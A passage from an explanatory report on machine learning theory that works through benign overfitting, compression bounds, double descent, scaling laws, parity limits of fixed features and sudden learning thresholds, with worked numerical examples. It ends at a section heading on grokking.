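Fitting a cubic to three points on the line y = x, at x = −1, 0 and 1, shows how the penalty works. Every curve of the form w₁x + w₃x³ with w₁ + w₃ = 1 passes through all three points, but some of these curves stray far from the line elsewhere. If the penalty is the same for both coefficients, the curve with the smallest penalty has w₁ = w₃ = ½ and predicts 5 at x = 2, where the line gives 2. With γ = 10, the curve with the smallest penalty has w₁ ≈ 0.99 and predicts 2.06. The full cubic can still fit any other three outcomes at the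 same positions.

Wilson also compared a penalised order-15 polynomial with an unpenalised one and with a parabola, on three problems of different complexity. The penalised polynomial matched or outperformed the others at every training-set size. This shows that flexibility plus a preference for simplicity is enough for benign overfitting. It doesn't explain how deep networks acquire their preference, because a person had to choose the polynomial's penalty and nobody designs the corresponding preference into a deep network.

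A closer reproduction uses a Gaussian process, a kernel method that assigns probabilities to possible functions before it sees any data. Wilson and Pavel Izmailov fitted one to CIFAR-10 with growing numbers of altered labels. It matched every training label, right or wrong, and its test accuracy declined steadily as the number of wrong labels rose, as Zhang and colleagues had found in networks. The marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model gave to the whole set of labels before seeing them, also fell. Unlike Rademacher complexity, it distinguishes real labels from random ones. The match is in the shape of the decline, which a kernel method can reproduce at much lower accuracy than a network.

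### A guarantee based on compression

Wilson answers the demand for a formal measure of simplicity with a bound that theorists have known for decades. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in a countable collection satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[ (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n ].

Here R(h) is the expected error on new data, and R̂(h) is the error on the n training examples. Δ is the range of possible losses, which is 1 for an error rate, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. P(h) is the weight the analyst gives model h before seeing the data, and the weights sum to at most 1. The bound's complexity penalty uses the weight of only the model that training selects, whereas capacity measures depend on the whole collection of models.

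A convenient choice gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions. If a computer file of b bits specifies the model, P(h) is about 2⁻ᵇ, and log 1/P(h) is about 0.693b. Take a model that compresses to 10,000 bits, 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, so that log 1/δ is 3.0. The gap is then at most √(6,934/100,000), or about 0.26. If the model misclassifies 5% of the training images, its error on new ones is at most 31%. The same formula gives very different results for other file sizes:

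| Description of the model | Bits | Largest gap between training and test error |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed to 1.25 kilobytes | 10,000 | 0.26 |
| Compressed to 18 kilobytes | 144,000 | 1.0 |
| Memorised random labels, at best | 166,000 | 1.07 |
| Small Inception, 32 bits per weight | 52.8 million | 19 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a gap of 1 or more guarantees nothing. The third row comes from counting the bits in the random labels. A label picked at random from ten classes takes 3.32 bits to record, so 50,000 labels take 166,000 bits. A network that has memorised them can almost never be compressed below that size, because anyone with the images could recover the labels from it. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for this network, but it can give a good one for a network that learned from true labels and compresses well.

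Wilson reports a bound by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues that guarantees, with at least 95% probability, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a model with millions of parameters. Under the simple formula above, even a model with no training errors would have to fit in about 4,000 bits to reach that figure, though more refined versions, known as PAC-Bayes bounds, need fewer bits. The guarantee, however, covers a network whose parameters the researchers had compressed into a much smaller space. Wilson says that such networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that newer bounds cover language models with billions of parameters without this kind of compression.

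Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object to this use of simplicity. Classical theory proves that a model from a small enough class will predict new data about as well as it fits the training data, whatever the data are like. They know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of a single model. They accept that compression bounds are valid, but argue that the bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible. That depends on the data, so they think appeals to simplicity involve an unstated assumption about the world. Zhang and colleagues had already found a related problem. One measure of a kernel model's simplicity is the size of its coefficients. When they preprocessed the MNIST images, this rose from about 220 to 390, which should have meant worse predictions, but the test error halved.

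Simplicity also depends on the language of the description. Wilson answers that a program translating one computer language into another takes kilobytes at most, which is negligible beside terabytes of training data. That answer suits language models but is poor for CIFAR-10, where the guarantee disappears at 18 kilobytes. The bound holds for any language fixed in advance, but a poorly chosen one can make it useless.

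Wilson and his critics disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. He states his assumption about data openly, cites evidence that both real datasets and trained networks tend to have short descriptions, and says it is still unknown why this tendency is stronger in larger networks. The criticism applies equally to his polynomial, because its penalty also helps only if the true function is fairly smooth. The criticism leaves benign overfitting partly unexplained, but it doesn't make deep networks any more of a special case.

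### Double descent in linear regression

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, the paper that named double descent, reported it in random forests and random-feature models as well as in neural networks. A random-feature model passes its input through a layer of random, untrained weights and fits an ordinary linear regression to the results. Wilson traces double descent to 1989, when Opper and colleagues described it for simple neural networks in a physics journal.

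Plain linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Let g be the number of features divided by the number of training examples. When g is below 1, least squares has a single solution. When g is above 1, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the expected error in the limit of many features and examples. If the features are independent with equal variance, and the noise in the outcomes has variance 1, then

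- variance = g/(1 − g) below g = 1, and 1/(g − 1) above it;
- bias = 0 below g = 1, and r²(1 − 1/g) above it.

Here r² is the sum of the squared true weights. Bias in this formula means squared error, so the two parts add up. With r² = 5, a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 5, and the regression has these:

| Features per example, g | Variance | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
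| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.45 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |

At g = 1 the error is infinite. The fourth-degree curve in the five-point example was at this threshold because it had as many parameters as points. Beyond the threshold, the regression can spread the noise across many weights. Suppose there is one training example with k features, all equal to 1, and its outcome is one unit too high. The smallest weights that fit it divide this mistake equally among the features, adding 1/k to each weight. On a new example with independent features of variance 1, the mistake adds k × (1/k)² = 1/k to the expected squared error, so its effect shrinks as k grows.

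Bias, by contrast, rises with g. The training examples cover only as many directions as there are examples, and the data give no information about the true weights in the other directions, which make up a fraction 1 − 1/g of the total. With r² = 5, the error after the peak falls to a minimum of 3.47 near g = 1.8, then rises toward 5, staying well above the error of 1 at g = 0.5. There is also no first descent, because below the threshold the model has no bias for extra features to reduce. This regression therefore reproduces the peak and the fall after it, but not the practical lesson people drew from deep learning that bigger models predict better.

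Hastie and colleagues recover that lesson by changing the data so that a few hidden variables determine the outcome and every feature is a noisy measurement of them, much as many imprecise thermometers in a room all measure one temperature. Each new feature then improves the estimate of the hidden variables, and the error keeps falling as g grows. When the features are independent, a well-chosen penalty on the weights always beats the unpenalised fit. With hidden variables and many features, the best penalty shrinks to zero, so it is best to fit the training data exactly. Whether a very large model helps depends here on the structure of the data, and the model is a linear regression throughout.

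Wilson's own demonstration uses data of the second sort, in which each feature is the outcome plus random noise. He sets the resulting curve beside that of ResNet-18, a standard image network, as its layers widen. Both curves have a second descent. He also compares an internal quantity called effective dimensionality:

N = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α).

The λᵢ measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions around the trained weights, and α is a small constant, so N is roughly the number of directions in which the data determine the weights. In both models, N rises until the model fits the training data perfectly, then falls. This shared pattern is better evidence of a common mechanism than two similar curves would be, although very different processes could still produce the same N.

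Alicia Curth and colleagues question the usual interpretation of double descent in older models. As Sterkenburg and colleagues summarise the argument, the curve returns to the textbook U shape if the horizontal axis shows the effective number of parameters instead of the raw count. On that reading, the second descent comes from models that have more parameters but are effectively simpler, which fits Wilson's account fairly well. Curth and colleagues did not examine deep learning, so deep networks could still differ from older models in this respect.

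The number of peaks in a curve does not show what type of model produced it. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) derives a third descent for a linear random-feature model whose training data come from two sources measured on very different scales. An extra peak appears when the number of features is close to the number of examples from the high-variance source. With more groups of data, the curve can have any number of peaks.

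Truly abrupt changes can also occur in models that aren't deep networks. In *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, Li and Goldenfeld (2026) treat the threshold at g = 1 as a phase transition in the physicist's sense. As a linear model approaches the threshold, its expected error grows in proportion to 1/|1 − g| and training takes longer and longer to settle. Below the threshold, training eventually erases the effect of the starting weights. Above it, a fraction 1 − 1/g of that effect remains permanently, because the training data don't constrain the weights in some directions. Simulations with 1,000 training examples matched the formulas. Li and Goldenfeld compare the change to the onset of superconductivity and suggest that it explains why neural networks generalise. But their calculation covers only a single-layer linear model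 with no learned features, so it establishes a sharp transition in regression and only suggests one in neural networks.

### Scaling laws in linear regression

Linear regression, like the word-pair tables described earlier, also improves smoothly with size. Wilson cites derivations of its scaling laws by Lin and colleagues and by Atanasov and colleagues, both from 2024. Suppose that leaving out the j-th most useful feature adds 1/j² to the loss. With unlimited data, a regression that uses the first p features has an avoidable loss equal to the sum of 1/j² over the remaining features, which is close to 1/p. Doubling the number of features then halves the avoidable loss. This power law comes from how usefulness declines across features and doesn't depend on learning them.

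The same property of data may explain deep networks' scaling laws, but learning features could change the exponent or the conditions under which the law holds. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) extends the mathematics to two simple kinds of network that learn features. When the task follows a power law, both kinds improve at the same rates, and both pass from benign to harmful overfitting as conditions change. These networks are shallow, so the results do not yet explain the exponents of large language models. Grokking, a sudden late rise in test accuracy, also occurs in linear models.

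### Matching curves and different causes

A regression and a network can produce the same curve for different reasons. Hastie and colleagues say their results should carry over to networks so large that training barely changes their weights. The output of such a network is nearly a linear function of those small changes, so training amounts to linear regression on features fixed by the random starting weights. Theorists call this lazy training. In other networks the features change during training, and Hastie and colleagues warn that this could significantly alter the behavior of a model that fits its training data exactly.

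The Guth and Ménard finding that persuaded Krakauer and colleagues would be a case of this kind if it holds up. In Guth and Ménard's image network, the pattern of learned weights changed at the double-descent peak, which cannot happen with a regression's fixed features. The weights vary more in some directions than in others. Before the peak, this variation fell off exponentially from one direction to the next, and at the peak it changed to a power law, which has no characteristic scale. Krakauer and colleagues take this as a new set of internal building blocks.

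They cited the result in 2025 as work in preparation, and no published version appears to have followed by December 2026. Related papers describe the weights of trained networks, but only the unpublished work supports the change of form at the peak. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) reports the exponential pattern in image networks and finds that it carries all the useful information, since about 30 directions were enough to preserve accuracy in a layer 128 units wide. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) reports that networks trained on different sets of natural images learn similar features. Even if others confirm the change of form, they would still need to show that this reorganisation causes the second descent, because the regression formulas produce a second descent without any reorganisation.

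### What Wilson considers distinctive

Wilson still considers some traits "relatively distinctive" to deep networks, including mode connectivity. Two training runs of the same network that start from different random weights also end with different weights. Researchers long assumed that high loss separated such solutions. In 2018 Timur Garipov, Wilson and others, and independently Felix Draxler and colleagues, found simple curved paths between solutions along which the training loss stays close to zero. Networks at different points on a path make different predictions on new inputs, so the path contains different functions rather than one function expressed by different weights.

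In a linear regression with more features than examples, solutions are trivially connected, because if two sets of weights both fit the data exactly, so does every point on the straight line between them. Paths between solutions are surprising in networks because the loss surface is not a single bowl. This trait has a partial precedent outside neural networks, in ensembles of decision trees whose yes-or-no tests have been softened so that gradient descent can train them.

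A second trait is breadth. Engineers once built a separate type of model for each kind of data, but now use transformers for most kinds. Wilson cites work in which a language model trained only to continue text forecast numerical time series about as well as models built for the purpose. A Gaussian process also does a modest kind of in-context learning, since it adapts to new examples without any change to its kernel. But that kernel fixes one notion of similarity in advance, whereas a pretrained transformer behaves more like a large collection of such models and selects among them according to the prompt. Wilson calls this degree of universality unprecedented. The reproductions described above do not address this difference in range, because each concerns a model fitted to a single task.

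Wilson gives most weight to representation learning, his term for what this report calls learned features. His example is predicting the angle at which a face is turned. Two photographs of different people at the same angle may have very different pixels, so a kernel that compares pixels treats them as dissimilar. A network can learn a representation in which they are close together, and can then predict an angle far from any in its training data. A fixed kernel would predict 60 degrees well enough from examples at 59 and 61 degrees, but it has little information to use when the nearest examples are far away.

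Here too he does not call networks unique. Statisticians can also learn a kernel from data, and in 2016 Wilson and colleagues fed the output of a deep network into a Gaussian process, trained the two together, and tested the combination on the face problem. He thinks networks are a relatively efficient way to learn features from high-dimensional input, though he says it is not entirely clear why. Reproducing deep-learning puzzles in models with fixed features cannot answer that question.

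## What mathematical theory says about learned features and sudden thresholds

Theorists have proved that, for some tasks, a tiny network with learned features can express rules that thousands of fixed features cannot approximate. In the standard example, parity, each input is a string of 50 random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three bits in secret positions. If the positions are 4, 17 and 32, the label is x₄x₁₇x₃₂. Knowing two of these bits doesn't help to guess the label, because the third is equally likely to keep or reverse the sign.

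There are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 ways to choose the three positions, and each gives a different rule. No two rules are correlated. For example, x₄x₁₇x₃₂ times x₄x₁₇x₄₀ equals x₃₂x₄₀, because every bit squared is 1, and x₃₂x₄₀ averages zero over random inputs. Mathematicians call such functions orthogonal.

### Why fixed features fail at parity

Suppose an analyst chooses 1,000 features before seeing any labels. Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a short proof, based on a 1993 argument by Andrew Barron, that limits how well weighted sums of those features can match the rules:

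1. Rewrite the features as at most 1,000 orthogonal functions u₁, u₂ and so on, each with an average square of 1. The possible predictions stay the same.
2. For any one rule, the best weighted sum explains a share of the variance equal to c₁² + c₂² + …, where cⱼ is the average of uⱼ times the rule.
3. Take a single uⱼ and add up its squared correlations with all 19,600 rules. The total is at most 1, just as the squared coordinates of an arrow of length 1 add up to at most 1.
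4. Adding these totals over all the functions gives at most 1,000, spread over 19,600 rules. On average, the features therefore explain at most 1,000/19,600, or 5.1%, of a rule's variance.

The same limit applies to a kernel method with 1,000 training examples, because the 1,000 functions k(x, xᵢ) that it weights depend on the training inputs but not on their labels. No choice of kernel avoids the limit, and neither does a clever choice of inputs, provided the analyst makes both choices before seeing the labels. The problem gets worse quickly as the number of hidden bits rises:

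| Hidden bits (out of 50) | Possible rules | Most that 1,000 features can explain, on average | Features needed to explain 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 82% | 1,103 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 5.1% | 17,640 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 0.43% | 207,270 |
| 5 | 2,118,760 | 0.05% | 1,906,884 |

These are averages over all the rules, and a feature set that happens to include x₄x₁₇x₃₂ matches that rule perfectly. The proof also concerns squared error, which can be large even when a prediction has the right sign. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) state a similar limit for the hinge loss, a common loss in classification, as long as the features and weights are not too large.

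A network needs only three hidden neurons. Let s = x₄ + x₁₇ + x₃₂. When s is −3, −1, 1 or 3, the label is −1, +1, −1 or +1. With ReLU(z) = max(0, z), a standard nonlinear function in deep networks, the formula

−1 + ReLU(s + 3) − 2 ReLU(s + 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 1)

gives the right label every time. Any of the other 19,599 rules needs only a different choice of which bits go into s. A network can make that choice during training by changing its first-layer weights, while a fixed-feature model would need to have features ready for every choice.

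Parity is an artificial task, but other tasks have a similar gap. *Approximate is Good Enough* (2020) discusses a result by Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir about a single ReLU neuron with normally distributed inputs. For a model with random fixed features to imitate that neuron, either the number of features or the size of the coefficients must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) proves a limit on fixed features for a broader family of data distributions by showing that the family contains parity problems.

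### What training needs

Gradient descent may not find a rule even if the network can express it. Barak and colleagues trained 15 network designs on inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, including two, three or four hidden bits. For every combination, they found a learning rate at which at least five of 25 random starts reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps.

Some of the successful networks had only ten hidden neurons and, with 30 inputs, about 320 parameters. Under lazy training, such a network would in effect have about 320 fixed features, which could explain at most 8% of a rule's variance on average across the 4,060 possible rules with three hidden bits. The networks that reached full accuracy must therefore have learned features.

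The first gradient already differs between the hidden bits and the others. Suppose there are five bits, two of them hidden, and one ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, so that it is active when most of the bits are +1. If the loss falls as the neuron's output agrees more with the label, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average of the label times that weight's bit, with inputs that don't activate the neuron counted as zero. Over the 32 possible inputs, this average is 6/32 for each hidden bit and −2/32 for each of the others. One step of gradient descent therefore raises the weights on the hidden bits and slightly lowers the rest.

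With k hidden bits out of d, the difference between the two pushes shrinks in proportion to d^(−(k−1)/2). An average over N examples has a random error of about 1/√N, so detecting the difference takes about d^(k−1) examples. Barak and colleagues' guarantee for complete training requires about d^(k+1). *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) lowers the requirement to d^(k−1) with a version of gradient descent that keeps only the sign of each slope and ignores small slopes. Its neurons raise a weighted sum to the power k, so the designer has to know k in advance.

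For three hidden bits out of 50, leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of examples is about 6 million in the 2022 guarantee (d^(k+1)) and 2,500 in the 2024 guarantee (d^(k−1)). The kernel figure is 17,640, so the 2022 guarantee does not show that networks need fewer examples than kernel methods. The 2024 guarantee does show this, but the advantage grows only roughly in proportion to d. The advantage in model size is much larger, because the number of neurons in both guarantees does not depend on d.

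The gap between learned and fixed features in the number of examples needed widens when learning part of a rule makes the rest easier to find. In x₄ + x₄x₁₇ + x₄x₁₇x₃₂, a network can find bit 4 from the first term, which makes it easier to find bit 17, and then bit 32. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) shows that this kind of staircase is necessary and nearly sufficient for two-layer networks to learn such rules efficiently. Kou and colleagues summarise later work in which a rule that adds one new bit at a time needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d. The staircase doesn't help fixed features, because the 5.1% limit still applies to the last term. If natural tasks often contain staircases, results on plain parity understate the advantage of feature learning.

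Large networks may also have an advantage while searching for the rule, even though a few neurons are enough to express it once it is found. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, study how many different features a two-layer network must start with before the gradient carries any information about the hidden bits. For the kind of starting weights they analyse, the number of distinct features times the number of examples must be about d^(k−1), so a network with more varied features can succeed with fewer examples. Adding copies of the same neuron would not help, because only distinct features count. The result applies to learners whose first-layer weights do not change when the measured gradient is zero.

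Gradient descent also fails when there are many hidden bits. If any subset of the bits may be hidden, it cannot learn the whole class in a number of steps that grows only as a power of d. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that the reason need not be that training gets stuck in a bad valley of the loss surface. It analyses a tree-shaped model that can express the parity of all n bits and whose loss surface has no bad valleys of the relevant kind. There is a downhill path from a half-learned solution, but it starts so flat that small steps hardly change the loss.

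### An old algorithm for the same task

Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the hidden bits easily when every label is correct. Write the bits and labels as 0 and 1, and let hᵢ be 1 if bit i is hidden. Each example is then an equation in which 1 + 1 counts as 0. Suppose that with three bits the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have labels 1, 1 and 0. The equations are

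h₁ + h₂ = 1, h₂ + h₃ = 1 and h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the last gives h₃ = 1, so h₂ = 0 and h₁ = 1. For 50 bits, a little over 50 random examples are usually enough, however many of the bits are hidden. Gradient descent fails in some of these cases because it works with averages over examples, whereas elimination uses each example exactly.

A few wrong labels ruin the method, because every error spreads through the later equations. Networks can tolerate some wrong labels, but the noisy problem is hard for all known algorithms. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that none solves it in time d^(o(k)), meaning with an exponent that grows more slowly than k.

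The parity proofs therefore show a gap between methods with fixed features and methods that learn them, not between old and new methods in general. Elimination succeeds because a person already knew that the rule was a parity. The proofs do not cover kernel machines that learn their features, or decision trees, whose tests depend on the labels. A decision tree still has trouble choosing its first split, because splitting on any single bit leaves the labels evenly divided.

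### Sudden thresholds in older models

In Barak and colleagues' experiments, accuracy usually stayed near chance for a long time and then rose quickly. Sharp thresholds like this do not require a deep network. Li and Goldenfeld analysed one in linear regression, and another well-known example occurs in principal component analysis when it is used to find the single direction of greatest variation.

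Suppose a dataset has 1,000 variables that are pure noise with variance 1, except that the variance along one hidden direction is 1.5. Statisticians call this a spiked covariance model, a name that Iain Johnstone introduced in 2001. Let p be the number of variables, n the number of examples and θ the extra variance, here 0.5. In the limit of large p and n, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one is

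(1 − p/(nθ²)) / (1 + p/(nθ))

when p/n is below θ², and zero otherwise. A value of 0 means that the estimate is unrelated to the true direction, and 1 means a perfect match. The threshold in this example is at 4,000 examples:

| Examples | Squared cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.14 |
| 8,000 | 0.40 |
| 16,000 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 0.86 |

Increasing the data from 2,000 to 4,000 examples does not help recover the hidden direction, but 8,000 examples are enough to recover much of it. This is because a sample of pure noise also varies more in some directions than in others. With 4,000 examples, the most variable direction in the noise has a sample variance of (1 + √(p/n))², or 2.25, and the hidden direction only just matches it. Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché proved the first theorem about this threshold in 2005, and Debashis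 Paul derived the formula for the angle between the estimated and hidden directions in 2007. Once the data pass the threshold, the match between the two directions improves continuously from zero, so the curve changes slope abruptly but does not jump.

The test error of a single-layer perceptron does jump if its weights are binary, meaning each is either +1 or −1. A "teacher" perceptron with secret weights labels random inputs, and the learner picks any set of weights that agrees with all the labels so far. In 1990 the physicist Géza Györgyi, as well as Haim Sompolinsky, Naftali Tishby and Sebastian Seung, calculated that the learner's test error falls abruptly from roughly a quarter to zero at about 1.25 examples per weight.

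A simple count shows why the improvement is not gradual. Consider the candidates that have a fraction f of their weights wrong. Their number grows like e^(N·H(f)), where H(f) = −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f). For large N, such a candidate disagrees with the teacher on a fraction ε = arccos(1 − 2f)/π of random inputs, so it survives each example with probability 1 − ε. After a examples per weight, the expected number of survivors is about

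e^(N·[H(f) + a·ln(1 − ε)]).

Once the bracket is negative, a large perceptron almost certainly has no survivors of that type. This happens at different points for different candidates:

| Share of weights wrong | Test error | Examples per weight that eliminate these candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 14% | 1.28 |
| 15% | 25% | 1.45 |
| 30% | 37% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The nearly correct candidates disappear early because there are so few of them. The last wrong candidates to be eliminated have about 15% of their weights wrong and a test error of about 25%. After that, only the teacher's own weights remain. The count gives a threshold of 1.45, which is a safe upper bound but higher than the 1.25 the physicists found, because a few unusually uninformative sets of examples inflate the expected number of remaining candidates.

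The jump occurs only if the learner can find a surviving candidate, which in principle means checking 2^N candidates. Sompolinsky and his colleagues found that for some training-set sizes, a gradual search can get stuck in poor solutions even though a perfect one exists. The threshold at which the data determine the solution can therefore differ from the threshold at which a training procedure finds it.

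### Why strict sharpness needs infinite size

With finitely many weights, the change from many survivors to none takes place over a range of training-set sizes. The survivor formula gives a rough idea of how wide the range is for candidates with 15% of their weights wrong:

| Weights, N | Expected survivors 2% below the threshold | Expected survivors 2% above it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
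| 1,000 | about 4,700 | 0.0002 |

A perceptron with 100 weights shows no clear break, while one with 1,000 weights changes drastically over the same 4% range. The change happens at a single point only in the limit of infinitely many weights. Principal component analysis likewise has a sharp corner in its curve only in the infinite limit, and the corner is rounded for any real dataset. In practice, a sharp transition is one that gets steeper as the system grows, so identifying one requires curves from systems of different sizes.

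Barak and colleagues proved a similar sharpening for a simplified network. It divides the input bits into k groups with one hidden bit in each, forms a weighted sum within each group and multiplies the sums together. For three groups, the weight v on each hidden bit grows at the rate

dv/dt = v²,

because each weight's push is the product of the other two. Starting from v = 1, the solution is v = 1/(1 − t), which stays small for a long time and then shoots up as t approaches 1. The other bits in a group of m add random noise of typical size √m, so the network does little better than guessing until v is about as large as √m. With 100 bits per group, v reaches 10 at t = 0.9, and the plateau takes up about 90% of the training time. With 10,000 bits per group, v has to reach 100, and the plateau takes up about 99%.

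*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent intelligence as the behaviour that a model approaches when its data, parameters and training steps all grow without bound, and derives conditions under which this limit exists. A model can approach the limit smoothly, without a sudden change at any particular size, so the results do not bear on whether abilities appear abruptly.

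### How many jumps can make a smooth curve

A model can improve smoothly overall even if it learns each skill suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise by assuming that the model learns the most frequently useful skills first and that the frequency of use follows a power law.

Suppose that lacking skill k adds 1/k² to the loss. After the first n skills, the avoidable loss is

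1/(n+1)² + 1/(n+2)² + 1/(n+3)² + …

Each term 1/k² is smaller than 1/(k−1) − 1/k and larger than 1/k − 1/(k+1). When these differences are added up, everything cancels except the first part, so the sum lies between 1/(n+1) and 1/n. The individual steps soon become too small to see:

| Skills learned | Avoidable loss left | Drop from the next skill | Drop as a share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
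| 1 | 0.645 | 0.25 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.0083 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 0.000098 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0009995 | 0.000000998 | 0.1% |

More generally, if the frequency of skill k is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the avoidable loss once a model has learned n skills is proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, this loss falls with model size with exponent α. If every skill requires the same number of relevant examples, learning rarer skills takes more text, so the loss falls more slowly with data, with exponent α/(α+1). With α = 1, halving the avoidable loss takes twice as many parameters or four times as much data.

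The sum of 1/k² also produced the scaling law for linear regression, where k numbered the model's features. A regression can therefore have the same loss curve as a network that learns separate skills abruptly. A network whose skills all improve gradually can have that curve too, because many gradual improvements can also add up to a power law. A smooth loss curve is therefore consistent with abrupt learning of individual skills, but it isn't evidence for it.

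### Training networks on many skills

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset of 500 parity problems, each with its own three hidden bits out of 100. Extra bits in the input indicated which problem to solve, and the frequencies of the problems followed a power law. The average loss of a network with one hidden layer fell roughly as predicted with more parameters, data or training. Loss on an individual problem hardly moved at first and then dropped. The experiment shows that smooth scaling can hide many steps when the data consist of separate skills, but the researchers built that separation into the data.

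*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for each skill's learning curve. The model has one ready-made feature for each skill and multiplies it by two adjustable numbers. Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to the other. When both start small, their product grows slowly at first, then faster, and finally levels off at the right answer, which gives an S-shaped curve. A linear model with the same features but only one number per skill has no such slow start. Abrupt learning in this model therefore comes from multiplying two layers of weights, and it happens even though the model learns no features.

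Nam and colleagues fitted one constant to a network learning a single skill. Their formula then predicted when a two-layer network would learn each of five skills. The constant slowed the model by a factor of 22 to account for the time a real network takes to learn the features.

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a version in which the network learns its features. A "teacher" network produces the outcomes by adding up the outputs of P neurons, each responding to a different direction in the input. A "student" network is trained to find those directions by gradient descent on fresh examples. The strength of the teacher's p-th neuron is proportional to p^(−β), with β above ½.

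The proof comes down to three steps:

- The student's match with a direction obeys nearly the same equation as the weight v in the simplified parity network. It therefore stays tiny and then rises suddenly, after a time inversely proportional to the neuron's strength, or proportional to p^β.
- Finding the direction removes a piece of the loss proportional to the square of the neuron's strength, or p^(−2β).
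- By time t the student has found about t^(1/β) directions, and the pieces still missing add up to roughly t^(−(2β−1)/β).

With β = 1, the model learns the p-th direction at a time proportional to p, which reduces the loss by an amount proportional to 1/p². The loss remaining at time t is then proportional to 1/t, as in the quantization example but with training time in place of the number of skills.

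Earlier models had assumed that the skills do not interfere with one another. Ren and colleagues had to prove this, because two student neurons can move toward the same direction. They showed that the first neuron to reach a direction cancels that part of the error, so the others can move toward different directions. They also showed that each rise takes a smaller share of training time as the number of inputs grows, so these steps too are strictly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many inputs. The theorem requires bell-curve inputs, directions at right angles, and far fewer teacher neurons than inputs. In a simulation with 2,048 inputs and 1,024 teacher neurons, which is far from meeting the last condition, the loss still fell at roughly the predicted rate.

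### What the idealised models leave out

Text does not come divided into labelled skills, so Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of them in Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. Average loss fell in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.083, although the largest model did not fit the curve. Under the quantization model, a network would have to learn more than 4,000 times as many skills to halve the avoidable loss at this rate. On some tokens the loss fell sharply at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that predicting a typical token draws on many skills. They concede that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation. They also note that the drops on single tokens could be noise, because they had only one training run per model size.

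They also tried to count the skills directly. They grouped 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, putting two tokens together if training on them would change the model's weights in similar ways. One group consisted of numbers that continue a numbered sequence. If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should fall off as a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That is consistent with the theory, but also with quite different exponents.

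The model is less accurate about training time. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), it usually predicts that loss falls more slowly with training steps than researchers observe. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which skills are learned one after another and each takes about the same time with modern optimisation methods. This makes the exponents for parameters and training steps match. But according to the paper, both models fail when the frequency of skill k is proportional to 1/k, because they then predict no power-law improvement.

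Real skills also depend on one another. A model that cannot add single digits is unlikely to learn to add long numbers, even if long sums are common in its training text, so frequency alone does not determine the order in which a model learns skills. Most of the proofs also concern two-layer networks, and other designs may learn different tasks easily. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers and simpler layered networks on parity problems in which about half the bits mattered. The transformers handled wrong labels better but had more difficulty with long parities. With a fixed number of training steps, adding more distinct examples sometimes made the transformers less accurate, because they learned more slowly. The comparison is uneven, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings.

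A benchmark for language models may require many skills. Michaud and colleagues expect scores to rise gradually if models learn those skills at widely different scales, and abruptly if the benchmark depends on one skill or on several learned at similar scales. The quantization model can therefore fit either kind of curve after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to identify the skills a benchmark requires and estimate their frequencies before looking at the scores.

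## Experiments on sudden learning in small networks and kernel machines

Sudden learning is easiest to study on tasks that can be described completely, such as arithmetic. Researchers can check every possible input and save a copy of the model at each stage of training.

### Grokking in a small transformer

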